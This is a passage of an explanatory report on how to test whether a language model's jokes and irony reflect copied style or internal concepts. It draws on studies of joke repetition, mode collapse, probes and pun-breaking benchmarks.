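# How to tell whether a language model's humour and irony come from imitated style or from internal concepts

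## What the two explanations claim and what each predicts

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Its developers train it on a very large body of human writing, including joke collections, comic dialogue and sarcastic replies on social media. Models trained this way can write puns, tell jokes and answer sarcastically, and there are two main explanations for why. The style explanation is that a model's humour or irony reproduces surface patterns of wording and format from its training text. The concept explanation is that the model has an internal representation of humour or irony that holds across wordings and topics and shapes what it writes.

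The pun "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." relies on two meanings of "projection". In map-making, a projection is a method of drawing the earth's curved surface on a flat sheet. In psychology, projection is attributing one's own feelings or faults to someone else, which could ruin a marriage. The word "cartographer" prepares the reader for the first meaning, and the failed marriage prepares the reader for the second.

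A model could produce this line in several ways. It could have stored the whole sentence (the next section covers where the pun comes from). It could have stored a template in which a tradesman suffers a misfortune and a term from his trade gives the cause, then filled in the blanks. Or it could represent a pun as one word with two readings, and have selected a word that allows both. Each of these would produce the same line, so the line alone gives little evidence of which one happened.

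### How a pun works

Most accounts of humour start from incongruity, the clash between two readings of a joke. *THInC* (De Marez, Winters and Rigouts Terryn, 2024) describes the resulting theory as a two-stage process in which the joke introduces an incongruity and the listener resolves it by applying a different rule. In the cartographer joke, a reader who takes "projection" in the map sense cannot explain the divorce until they switch to the psychological sense.

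Incongruity-resolution theory is loosely defined. Ritchie points out in *Variants of Incongruity Resolution* that some theorists place the clash inside the situation described, others between two interpretations of the text, and others between the set-up and the punchline. They also disagree about whether the resolution removes the incongruity or only reduces it. Ritchie finds only a weak claim common to all versions, which is that humour involves some incongruity and that this incongruity is systematically related to the rest of the setting. That is enough to design tests on puns, where the two readings are easy to name, but it gives less guidance on absurd humour, where it may be unclear what a listener resolves.

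For puns there is also a mathematical version. Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, studied puns on words that sound alike, such as "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." Let *w* be the words of the sentence, *m* the reading (hare or hair), and *f* a list that marks which words bear on that reading. Their model splits the joint probability of *m* and *f* into two factors:

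P(m, f | w) = P(m | w) × P(f | m, w)

The first factor gives a measure of ambiguity, the entropy of P(m | w), which is zero when one reading is certain and greatest when both are equally likely. The second gives a measure of distinctiveness. If F₁ and F₂ are the distributions of *f* under the two readings, distinctiveness is D(F₁‖F₂) + D(F₂‖F₁), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Distinctiveness grows as the sets of words supporting the two readings overlap less. A pun needs both ambiguity and distinctiveness. "I went to the bank" is ambiguous, but it isn't funny because the river and money readings aren't supported by separate groups of words.

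To test the measures, Kao and colleagues had 100 people rate 235 sentences for funniness. Of these, 65 were puns, 130 were ordinary sentences with the same ambiguous words, and 40 were puns that an assistant, unaware of the hypothesis, had "de-punned" by replacing one word. Replacing "magician" with "professor" in one pun barely changed its ambiguity (from 0.570 to 0.575), but lowered its distinctiveness from 3.405 to 2.698 and its funniness rating from 1.714 to 0.328. Across all the sentences, the two measures together accounted for only 14.5 per cent of the variance in the ratings, so they leave out much of what makes a pun good, although they do identify what must be removed to spoil one.

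*What's in a pun?*, a study of how the sound of puns affects their funniness, uses an existing distinction between joke competence (the ability to tell whether a text is a joke) and humour competence (the ability to appreciate it). The dispute between the two explanations is about joke competence and the ability to produce jokes that work. Neither explanation depends on whether a model enjoys jokes.

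### Irony and thoughts about thoughts

The traditional account of irony is that the speaker says one thing and means the opposite. Sperber and Wilson's *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981) proposed instead that the speaker echoes a thought in order to reject it. A later survey of their theory, Wilson and Sperber's *Relevance Theory* (2004), gives the example of Peter and Mary leaving a party, which Peter calls fantastic. Mary repeats the word scornfully. She is talking about Peter's opinion, and her tone shows that she rejects it.

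The echo account covers cases that the traditional one misses. Suppose John keeps failing to repay Mary and has offered her a series of feeble excuses. When Mary reports that he "forgot to go to the bank", she may be mocking the latest excuse, though her sentence is not plainly false and she does not mean its opposite. The echoed thought need not have been spoken aloud. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, argue that a speaker can always echo general wishes and norms. In their example of a standard irony, Mary says "It's lovely weather" to Peter in a downpour. On their account, she could be echoing a forecast, a hope of Peter's, or the general wish for a fine day. This also explains why people blame by apparent praise much more often than they praise by apparent blame. Apparent praise can always echo the wish for things to go well, but "John was certainly knocked out early",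 said of a tennis player who has reached the semi-final, works as irony only if somebody expected or wanted him to lose.

Clark and Gerrig, in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), gave a rival account. The ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person addressing an uninitiated audience, and she intends her real listeners to see through the pretense. On this view, Mary is pretending to be someone foolish enough to praise the rain. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some writers have found the two theories impossible to tell apart and that others have combined them. The choice between them matters little for testing a model. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, work from the claim both theories share, that the speaker conveys, without stating it, a dismissive attitude towards a thought or towards those who might hold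 it.

Sarcasm here means irony aimed at a target. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) reports that most studies treat sarcasm as a kind of irony and that most computational linguists use the two words interchangeably, so results on "sarcasm detection" generally bear on irony too.

To follow Mary's remark, Peter has to think that Mary considers the idea of lovely weather ridiculous, which is a thought about her thought about a thought. Sperber (2000), in his *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, calls such second-order representations, which represent other representations, metarepresentations. Wilson and Sperber cite experimental evidence that understanding irony takes a second-order ability, while understanding metaphor takes only a first-order one. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe some of the evidence from children, a 2008 study by Filippova and Astington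 of five-, seven- and nine-year-olds in which success on a second-order false-belief task (working out what one person wrongly believes about another person's belief) predicted understanding of irony, even after controls for age, memory, vocabulary and sensitivity to tone of voice. They add that the correlation could have more than one explanation. The second-order ability might be needed to grasp the speaker's attitude, or it might serve mainly to tell irony from a lie.

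To get the cartographer pun, a reader needs to know two senses of a word and something about maps and marriages, but doesn't need to consider what anyone believes. A model might therefore represent puns well and irony badly, or the reverse, so a positive result for one should not count as a result for the other.

People describe the whole subject as meta-cognitive because irony involves thinking about thinking. The label conflates two abilities. Metarepresentation is having a thought about another thought, such as recognising that a speaker does not believe what she says. Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking, which for a model would mean tracking whether it is itself joking or being ironic. A model could recognise Mary's irony reliably and still have no usable record of when it is being ironic itself. Applied to irony, the concept explanation requires some form of metarepresentation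 but not metacognition, which needs separate tests.

### What training puts into a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. Developers don't label which passages are jokes. They save copies of the model during pretraining, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to see when an ability appeared.

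Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, on comparisons between better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The model can pick up a playful or dry manner at this stage too, whether or not developers intend it.

While a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers at each token, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a property, such as humour. They often find one by comparing average activations on texts with and without the property. One kind of test uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Another is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes to see whether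 the output changes as expected.

### The two explanations at their strongest

The style explanation is harder to refute if it claims that models reproduce surface patterns than if it claims that they recite jokes. Much humour and irony follows such patterns, and Zeng and Li collect many of them. One study found 15 evaluative words at the core of many ironic expressions and built search patterns from them, such as a subject followed by "would love". Others list words like "definitely", "really" and "indeed" as signs of an echo. In Chinese, certain set phrases trigger the ironic reading with little help from context. A model that had stored a few thousand such constructions, with a sense of which topics go with which, could keep producing sarcasm without representing anybody's attitude to anything.

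Detection results support the same conclusion. De Marez and colleagues built a system on theories of humour, using 155 features such as sudden bursts of anger in the text. It separated jokes from non-jokes with an F1 score of 0.851 (F1 combines the share of real jokes found with the share of texts labelled as jokes that really were jokes; 1 is perfect). An ordinary fine-tuned language model with no theory of humour built in scored 0.943. We can't tell from the score alone whether that model had picked up on the two readings or on the way people phrase jokes on Twitter, where most of the test material came from.

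A correct explanation of a joke is also weaker evidence of internal concepts than it seems. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT to explain the 25 jokes it told most often and judged 23 of the explanations valid. But more than one explanation used the same wording, calling the joke a play on words, "specifically on the word" in question. A defender of the style explanation can reply that pun explanations are another genre with stock phrases a model can imitate.

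The case for the concept explanation begins with the limits of such cues. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that no single keyword always signals sarcasm. "Yeah, right", for example, may be sincere agreement or sarcastic dismissal. The reply depends on which was meant, so during pretraining a model will predict it better if it infers from the context whether the speaker was sincere, and carries the result forward, than if it relies on the phrase. The same holds for thousands of unrelated phrasings, so a single reusable variable could replace a separate pattern for each. This is a reason to think that pretraining rewards such a variable, but whether a given model has acquired one is an empirical question.

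Both explanations are compatible with a model having learned everything it has from data. People also learn irony from examples, and no one concludes that they lack the concept, so the fact that a model learned humour or irony from its training text does not support the style explanation. The explanations differ on whether the model stored surface patterns or a variable that stays the same across wordings. The concept explanation requires some quantity in the activations to change when the joke or irony is added or removed, and to stay roughly constant when only the wording changes. It also requires the model to use that quantity, so that altering it alters what the model writes.

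Kao and colleagues' work on puns helps to distinguish the two explanations. They computed ambiguity and distinctiveness from word frequencies and people's ratings of how closely pairs of words are related, and none of these inputs involved humour. A model could likewise produce "projection" because the word is associated with both "cartographer" and "marriage". If it relied on separate associations for each pun, it would be doing an advanced kind of pattern-matching. If it computed something like the two measures, with high values for any sentence in which separate groups of words support two readings, and used the result to choose words, it would have a concept of punning in the sense at issue, even if that concept were built from simple data about words.

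The word "distilled" is confusing in this debate because it has two senses. When people say that a model's wit is distilled from human writing, they mean that pretraining compressed what many texts have in common into one set of parameters. In the technical sense, distillation means training a model on outputs from another model, or from the same model under instructions. For example, a developer might instruct a model to write a thousand dry replies, then train it on those replies without the instruction so that it becomes dry by default. Evidence about one process is not evidence about the other, because a model may have formed a concept of irony in pretraining and then picked up a few stock sarcastic phrases from a teacher model. From here on, this report uses "distillation" only in the technical sense.

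### Changing the wording or removing the joke

All the tests follow from one design with two factors. One changes the wording and keeps the joke, or keeps the wording and removes the joke, and sees which change the model responds to. For the pun, the four cells might look like this:

| | Joke present | Joke removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." (a) | "The plumber's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." (b) |
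| New wording | "My wife surveys land for a living. She left because I had no respect for boundaries." (c) | "My wife surveys land for a living. She left because I had no respect for her work." (d) |

Let a, b, c and d also stand for the model's response to each cell, for example the reading of a humour probe or the probability that the model calls the text a joke. Then

effect of the joke = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

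effect of the wording = [(a + b) − (c + d)] / 2

If the style explanation is right, the wording effect should be large and the joke effect small, because the plumber's sentence keeps nearly all the words and the whole rhythm of the original. If the concept explanation is right, the joke effect should be large and the wording effect small. The two differences in the first formula are worth examining separately, because their average would hide a case where a − b is large and c − d is close to zero, which would mean the model responds to the joke only in its familiar form.

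The cells need to be chosen carefully, because a change meant to remove a joke may not remove it. Replacing "plumber" with "accountant" still leaves a joke, because accountants make financial projections. Some humour may also remain after a pun is removed. In the ratings that Kao and colleagues collected, the de-punned sentences were less funny than the puns but funnier than ordinary sentences. The test should therefore include human ratings of all four cells and compare the model with those ratings rather than with the designer's labels.

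Irony allows a cleaner version because the words can stay the same while the situation changes. "Lovely weather" is ironic when Mary says it in a downpour and sincere when she says it in sunshine. "A good day to leave the umbrella at home" can serve as the new wording in the same two situations. The irony is easier to see when the speaker can echo an earlier remark. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe an experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues in which a speaker who had found her way said "We are definitely lost!" People were more likely to hear this as ironic if someone had earlier said "We are getting lost!" A test writer can include such a remark, for example by having Peter promise sunshine at breakfast, or leave it out to make the item harder.

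Even so, a model could pass the weather test with the crude rule that a positive word beside an unpleasant event means irony. Two further items would reveal this kind of shortcut. In the first, a farmer says "Lovely weather" in the first downpour after a long drought. The farmer means it, but the rule labels the remark ironic. In the second, which Sperber and Wilson discuss, a mother looks at her child's filthy room and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." She does love such children, but the remark is still ironic because only a tidy room would have given her reason to make it. A rule that reverses the literal meaning would wrongly conclude that she dislikes tidy children.

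### The mixed case

Both explanations may be partly right, and human irony offers a parallel. Sperber and Wilson discuss fixed expressions such as "fat chance", which began as real ironies but which listeners now interpret by an "automatic interpretive routine", without noticing any echo. The full mechanism remains available, and a suitable context can revive the original irony. A model might likewise handle stock phrases and familiar joke formats with learned patterns, and use a more general representation only where no pattern fits. It might also have a concept that determines when to joke while stored templates supply the wording, or a concept that is active when it reads jokes but plays little part when it writes them. Any of these models would give mixed results, so it would be useful to ask which mechanism produces which part of the model's humour.

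The table lists what each explanation predicts. These predictions are only tendencies, because a model that has learned enough patterns can produce several of the results in the concept column, and a model with a weak or narrow concept can look as if it is imitating style. The entry on spread applies to a model that has been trained further on humour or sarcasm in one subject or format.

| Test | Style explanation | Concept explanation | Mixed case |
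|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Many jokes match training text or fill known templates | Many working jokes have no close source | Old formats with new content |
| Altered jokes | Response follows the wording; broken jokes still pass as jokes | Response follows the joke; reworded jokes still count | Good on ordinary changes, poor where a famous joke is nearby |
| Activations | A probe trained on one format fails on others | One probe works across formats and topics | The probe carries over to some kinds of humour only |
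| Steering | Output gains markers such as exclamation marks and stock phrases | Output gains jokes that work, on topics not used to find the direction | More attempts at humour, in a few familiar shapes |
| Order of learning | Each format appears separately, as its examples accumulate | Unrelated formats improve at about the same checkpoint | Stock formats first, wider ability later |
| Spread after training | New humour stays close to the trained wording and subject | Humour spreads to new subjects and takes new forms | The inclination to joke spreads, along with the trained phrases |

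## Checking whether the jokes are copied

Reciting a stored joke takes no concept of humour, so the easiest test is to check whether a model's jokes already exist. The tester collects a large sample of its jokes, counts how many are different, and looks for earlier copies.

### How to run the check

A tester should ask for a joke several hundred times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier jokes can't influence later ones. The requests should vary in wording, and some should name a topic, because "tell me a joke" gets only the model's default jokes.

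Next, group the outputs that make the same joke in different words. "Why did the bicycle fall over?" and "Why didn't the bicycle stand up by itself?" both lead to "two-tired", so they count as one joke. A useful summary is the chance that two jokes drawn at random from the sample are the same. If joke *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the sample, then

chance of a repeat = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

One divided by this chance gives the number of equally common jokes that would produce the same amount of repetition.

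The tester then searches for each distinct joke. A few developers, including the makers of the OLMo models, publish their training text, so the tester can search it for the joke's exact words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For most commercial models, the tester has to search the web instead. Finding near matches requires a looser measure, such as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct content words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

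ChatGPT's most frequent joke in early 2023 was "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field." In an undated list of puns on Will Styler's homepage, the scarecrow "gets" the award and the answer has no "because". A search for the exact sentence would miss this match, but the two versions share four of six distinct content words, a score of 0.67, if "win" and "get" count as content words.

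The tester then has to decide whether a match is a copy or a common idea. Anyone who puns on "outstanding in his field" needs somebody who excels and who stands in a field, so two people could arrive at that punchline independently. But the pun would also work with a farmer instead of a scarecrow, and without an award. When a model's joke shares such optional details with an existing one, copying is the more likely explanation. The tester also has to check dates, because Styler's list can't by itself show that the joke is older than ChatGPT.

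Two controls help interpret the results. Searching for jokes the tester knows are in the corpus shows how often the search misses a copy. Searching for puns people have just written on the same topics shows how often an independent joke resembles an old one.

### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting ran this kind of count on ChatGPT in the last ten days of January 2023. They made about a thousand requests in ten wordings, each in a new conversation, and received 1,008 jokes. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and removing opening remarks and differences in formatting left 128. After they grouped different wordings of the same pun, 25 jokes made up about 90 per cent of the outputs (the paper gives both 917 and 909). The four most common, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and atoms, made up half. From the counts they list, the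 chance that two outputs picked at random were the same joke is about 0.077, the same as if there were 13 equally common jokes.

An ordinary internet search turned up all 25 in the same wording. About half of the other 99 outputs altered the frequent jokes, and some of these no longer worked as jokes. In one existing joke, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants "cold hard cash". In another, he puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. ChatGPT twice wrote that he puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which has the form of both jokes but no pun. We would expect this mistake from a model joining stored pieces, and it is harder to explain if the model was looking for a phrase with two meanings.

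Jentzsch and Kersting first suspected that the developers had written a fixed list of jokes into the program. The uneven frequencies counted against this, because jokes picked at random from a list should appear about equally often. They then presumed that the model had memorised the most frequent jokes during training, perhaps in the stage that uses human feedback, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

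When Jentzsch and Kersting named a topic, repeatedly asking for a joke about machine learning, ChatGPT gave different jokes in the same question-and-answer format. In one, an algorithm was pessimistic because it had "a negative bias". This uses two senses of "bias", although they thought that such jokes fell slightly short of working. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes ChatGPT's answers to an open request and isn't an estimate of how much of its humour was copied under all requests.

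### Why models repeat themselves

The count concerns a model from early 2023, but newer models also repeat themselves. *Persona Generators* (2026), a study of ways to create varied synthetic characters, found that jokes written with standard prompts clustered around a few subjects, including skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. Atoms and skeletons were also among ChatGPT's 25. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of jokes that recent models had written on the same topic, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes from direct requests averaged 1.83. Both studies measured similarity rather than counting recurring jokes, so they can't show whether the share of repeats has changed since 2023.

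Researchers call this tendency mode collapse: a model gives the same few answers although it could give many. Zhang and colleagues argue that one cause lies in the human ratings used in post-training, because people prefer text that feels familiar. They write the reward that an answer *y* to a request *x* receives as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives that answer, and ε is noise. The weight α measures how strongly raters favour typical text for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one pretrained model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

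Reinforcement learning then raises the reward while a penalty, with weight β, keeps the model close to its pretrained state. Among answers of equal real quality, the best solution gives each one a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates existing differences in probability. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the pretrained model tells one twice as often as the other. With an illustrative γ of 5, the trained model tells it 2⁵ = 32 times as often. The less frequent joke still has a small chance of appearing, and an original joke might too, so a model that repeats itself heavily may still be able to do more than copy.

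The estimate comes from ratings of helpful answers, so applying it to jokes means assuming that people judge jokes in a similar way. Researchers also disagree about which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and training on preferences reduced it. Zhang and colleagues, however, measured poems from successive versions of one open model and found a large drop at both stages. Their diversity score, based on how far the meanings of the outputs differ, was 45.4 per cent for the pretrained model, 20.8 per cent after training on example answers and 10.8 per cent after training on preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collapse isn't inevitable, and that with some models and datasets the outputs vary more than the human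 text they should resemble. Anyone testing a particular model should therefore measure how much it repeats itself.

### Asking for several jokes at once

If collapse hides jokes that a model could tell, a different request may bring them out. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and their probabilities, as in "Tell 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities". They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for a distribution gives a varied set, because that is the most typical response to such a request.

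In their comparison of jokes, 30 people rated 90 pairs on ten topics. Direct requests scored 1.83, as above. Asking for a plain list of jokes raised the score to 2.93, and also asking for probabilities raised it to 3.01. The list alone produced 1.10 of the 1.18 points gained. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports similar findings for other kinds of question, and leaves verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. For the copying test, asking for ten different jokes on a topic is probably enough.

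Since the model's parameters stay the same, the gain in variety shows that the model could already produce more than the jokes it repeated. But the new jokes may be copies too, because a model that had memorised ten thousand jokes could give a very diverse sample without inventing any.

This is a real possibility, because Zhang and colleagues suggest that verbalized sampling recovers something close to the frequencies in the pretraining text. To check this, they counted how often each US state's name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of such text, then asked models to generate state names with probabilities. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the average stated probabilities came close to the corpus frequencies, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.12 (zero would be a perfect match). RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, which its developer, Anthropic, doesn't publish. But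 if the same pattern holds for jokes, a wider sample will contain more of the jokes in general circulation, so the tester should repeat the search for copies on the wider sample.

### A million poems

A much larger study of poetry gives an idea of how much a model's usual output can hide. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models write a request for each combination. They gave the requests to 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and collected 1,130,888 poems.

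The poems were very repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and one family, Ministral, opened 16.8 per cent of its poems with "in twilight's hush". But each model also had a large range of rhymes, with at least 3,794 different rhyming words and 9,817 different pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. The most common 1 per cent of pairs accounted for between 31 and 50 per cent of all rhymes, depending on the model. In a much smaller collection of 1,442 published human poems, with a different mix of forms and subjects, the most common 1 per cent accounted for 12 per cent.

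Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, meaning that the models can produce varied work but seldom do. At first they doubted whether the models could rhyme at all, because ordinary samples seemed to contain only a few stock rhymes.

Matthews and Hamilton studied poems, not jokes, and limit their claims to English poetry and the models they tested. Rhyme is also an easy case for their argument, because a rare rhyme still rhymes, while an unusual pun may not be funny. Their measures compare the poems with one another, not with training text, so they cannot show how many of the rarer rhymes come from lines the models had read. The most useful lesson for jokes is that a tester may need a large sample. If a model gives an original joke once in a thousand requests, a tester needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

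### Where the cartographer pun comes from

The pun about the cartographer's marriage appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the card, earlier Claude Opus models "largely recycle puns which can be found online", while the new model comes up with "decent and seemingly novel ones". The card includes two other examples. In one, a Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities as evidence arrives) says he will probably come to a party but will "update" the speaker. In the other, a philosopher who fears commitment is always "Kierke-guarding his options", a play on Søren Kierkegaard's name.

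This is an impression from a part of the card titled "Impressions", which collects outputs that staff found striking or amusing. Anthropic doesn't say how many puns it examined or whether and how it searched for earlier copies, and it doesn't compare the models on the same requests. A day after publication, it removed a quotation from the same subsection because it had credited Claude Opus 4.6's words to Mythos Preview. The correction doesn't identify the quotation, which may have had nothing to do with puns, but the error is a reason to want records of which model wrote each output.

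Three web searches for the cartographer pun and one for the Kierkegaard pun found no copy, but they did find an earlier joke based on the same idea as the cartographer pun. The xkcd web comic *Map Projections* (2011) matches people's favourite map projections to their personalities. In its caption, someone accused of disliking a map because it challenges his cultural assumptions asks whether his accuser might be "projecting". The joke depends on the same two senses of the word, but it has no cartographer and no marriage. Its Jaccard similarity to the cartographer pun is zero, unless the search treats "projection" and "projecting" as one word.

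By the standard applied to the scarecrow, this is a common idea and not a copy. Anyone looking for a pun about maps is likely to think of "projection", and the optional details differ. The model may have learned from the comic or similar jokes that the word makes a good pun. It may equally have arrived at the word from its two meanings.

A failed search is weak evidence that no copy exists, because web search engines don't reliably match exact phrases. Suppose that half of all puns like these have a copy online and that a search finds an existing copy half the time. One miss then lowers the chance that a copy exists from 50 to 33 per cent. Further misses lower it less than they would if the searches were independent, because a search is likely to miss a page that an earlier one missed. People have already reposted the system card's puns on forums, so future testers will have to discard any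 match that first appeared after April 2026. Later models may also learn the puns from those pages.

A forum reader objected that the three puns share a structure, an objection that no search could answer. Each pun names a kind of professional, reports something about his life and finishes with wordplay drawn from his field. The reader saw a new kind of novelty, but "in a rigid structure", and allowed that the model might do more than the published examples show. The objection has force because filling in a template can also produce new sentences, as with ChatGPT's jokes about machine learning. But people also write puns to this pattern, and staff who liked one such pun may have picked two more of the same kind. Asking the model for several hundred puns, including some in formats without a professional, would show whether it depends on the structure.

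Even a perfect web search could miss a copied joke, because Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on private datasets and on text generated by other models, and jokes from those sources might never have appeared online. Searching all the training text would solve this problem but would not rule out the template explanation. A missing match therefore shows, at most, that the model did not store the whole joke, and is not by itself evidence that the model has a concept of humour.

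A close match that predates the model is much firmer evidence of copying, but only for that joke. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people, too, mostly tell jokes they have heard before. Someone who retells an old joke at the right moment may still understand it, and a model that recites the scarecrow joke might also represent what makes it a pun. To find out, the tester has to try altered versions of the joke.

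## Testing the model on altered and unfamiliar jokes

A tester can change a known joke so that it is no longer funny while keeping most of its words, or write a joke that no model has been trained on. Both take more work than the usual method, which is to give a model a mix of jokes and ordinary sentences and count how many it labels correctly.

### Why detection scores don't settle the question

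*Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (Borodach, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) trained models to sort short texts into five types of joke (absurdity, dark humour, irony, wordplay and social commentary) and a sixth class of ordinary sentences. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that classifies text instead of writing it, reached an average F1 score of 0.86, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 0.85. Borodach and colleagues assumed that a model which classifies jokes well understands them. But the dark jokes, ironic jokes and wordplay each came from websites that supplied no other type. All 115 dark jokes came from one site, and 273 of the 378 wordplay jokes came from Will Styler's list. A classifier could get many of these jokes right by learning how each site phrases them.

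Collections of puns have a similar weakness. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, trained RoBERTa on a standard collection and got an F1 score of 0.925 on examples held back from training. On two other sets, which pair each pun with a version without the joke, the score fell to 0.640 and 0.657. Half the texts in those sets are puns, so a program that answered "pun" every time would have scored 0.667.

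The standard collection contains many stock formats, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In its test set, 171 of the 173 examples in six such formats were puns. To see whether larger models also rely on the format, Zangari and Marcuzzo assembled 100 puns and 100 non-puns in each one. One pun reads "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and the matching non-pun replaces "a joke" with "chaotic". Across seven large models, precision (the share of texts labelled as puns that are puns) was 15 to 21 percentage points lower on these texts than on the standard collection. DeepSeek-R1 found 98 per cent of the puns, but about three in ten of the texts it labelled as puns were not puns.

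Detectors also miss humour in unfamiliar forms. For *Dark & Stormy* (2025), Govindarajan and Biester collected 1,778 entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which invited people to write the worst possible opening sentence for a novel. A detector trained on puns, satire and short jokes gave these sentences about the same humour scores as the openings of ordinary novels.

### Surprise and distance between meanings

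Other researchers have tried measures based on a theory of humour. If a joke depends on incongruity, part of it should be hard to predict. Researchers usually measure this with surprisal, which is −log P for a token that has probability P given the words before it. Govindarajan and Biester cite earlier studies in which humorous headlines were less predictable than others, and in which replacing unlikely words with more likely ones could remove the humour.

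Their own figures show that surprisal is a poor guide to whether a text is a joke. They counted a token as surprising if it fell outside the 1,000 that a small language model considered most likely. Contest entries contained 5.1 such tokens on average and ordinary jokes 2.0, but the entries were almost four times as long, so the rate per hundred tokens was about 7 for the entries and 11 for the jokes. GPT-5's own contest entries were about as long as the human ones but contained 9.2 surprising tokens per sentence. They also contained more rare adjective-noun pairs, such as "tragic omelet". The style explanation predicts this excess, because a model that copies the markers of a genre may overdo them. But people writing parody exaggerate too, and Govindarajan and Biester didn't test whether the imitations were funny.

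Ranking versions of the cartographer pun by surprisal would probably put them in the wrong order. "Projection" is easier to predict after "cartographer" than after "plumber", so breaking the joke by swapping in "plumber" would raise the word's surprisal. A random word in place of "projection" would be more surprising still.

Measures of semantic distance don't predict ratings well either. De Ponte (2026), in *Jokes Aside*, studied jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z", such as "I like my ice like I like my dreams, crushed". He used language models to turn each phrase into a vector, and took the cosine of the angle between two vectors as a measure of how closely the phrases are related. This gave four quantities:

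obviousness = cos(X, Z)

compatibility = cos(Y, Z)

comparison = cos(XZ, YZ)

symmetry = the difference between obviousness and compatibility

In theory, a good joke scores high on obviousness and compatibility, because Z suits both X and Y. It scores low on comparison, because "crushed ice" and "crushed dreams" are far apart, and has a small difference on the symmetry measure, because both readings work about equally well. On 521 jokes, the best model built on these quantities predicted the star rating correctly 57.1 per cent of the time. An earlier set of measures, based on word frequencies and a dictionary, had reached 61.5 per cent. On about 1,900 puns, the best result was 51.1 per cent. Better-rated jokes tended to be more symmetrical, and De Ponte suggests that symmetry may be necessary for humour but not enough on its own.

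All the texts in his data were jokes, so his results concern how good a joke is, not whether a text is a joke. This fits the findings of Kao and colleagues, whose measures identified what spoils a pun but explained little of how funny people found it. When writing test items, a tester can still use such measures to check that a broken version has lost support for one of its readings.

### Breaking a pun by changing one word

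Zangari and Marcuzzo built a set called PunBreak from 200 puns, half of which play on one word with two meanings and half on words that sound alike. They broke each pun in four ways by replacing the pun word. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", the pun word is "dragon" and the hidden phrase is "drag on". They replaced "dragon" with "wyvern" (a synonym of the pun word), "prolong" (a synonym of the hidden phrase), "brag gone" (a nonsensical sound-alike) and "tick" (a random word). PunBreak contains the 200 originals, the 800 broken versions and 100 unrelated control sentences, for a total of 1,100 texts.

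The researchers asked seven models whether each text contained a pun, and ran the test three times. They report each model's results with the prompt that had worked best for it in earlier tests. For six of the models, that prompt defined a pun, gave six examples and asked for the two words behind any pun. Mistral 3 did best with a plain yes-or-no question. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model labelled as puns. The texts in the columns to the right of "Original" are not puns, so the figures there are error rates.

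| Model | Original | Synonym of pun word | Synonym of hidden word | Sound-alike | Random word | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 63 | 41 | 68 | 43 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 91 | 65 | 49 | 77 | 51 | 6 |
| Mistral 3 (24B) | 89 | 71 | 56 | 63 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 93 | 74 | 60 | 81 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 75 | 65 | 90 | 58 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (70B) | 96 | 71 | 61 | 90 | 66 | 17 |
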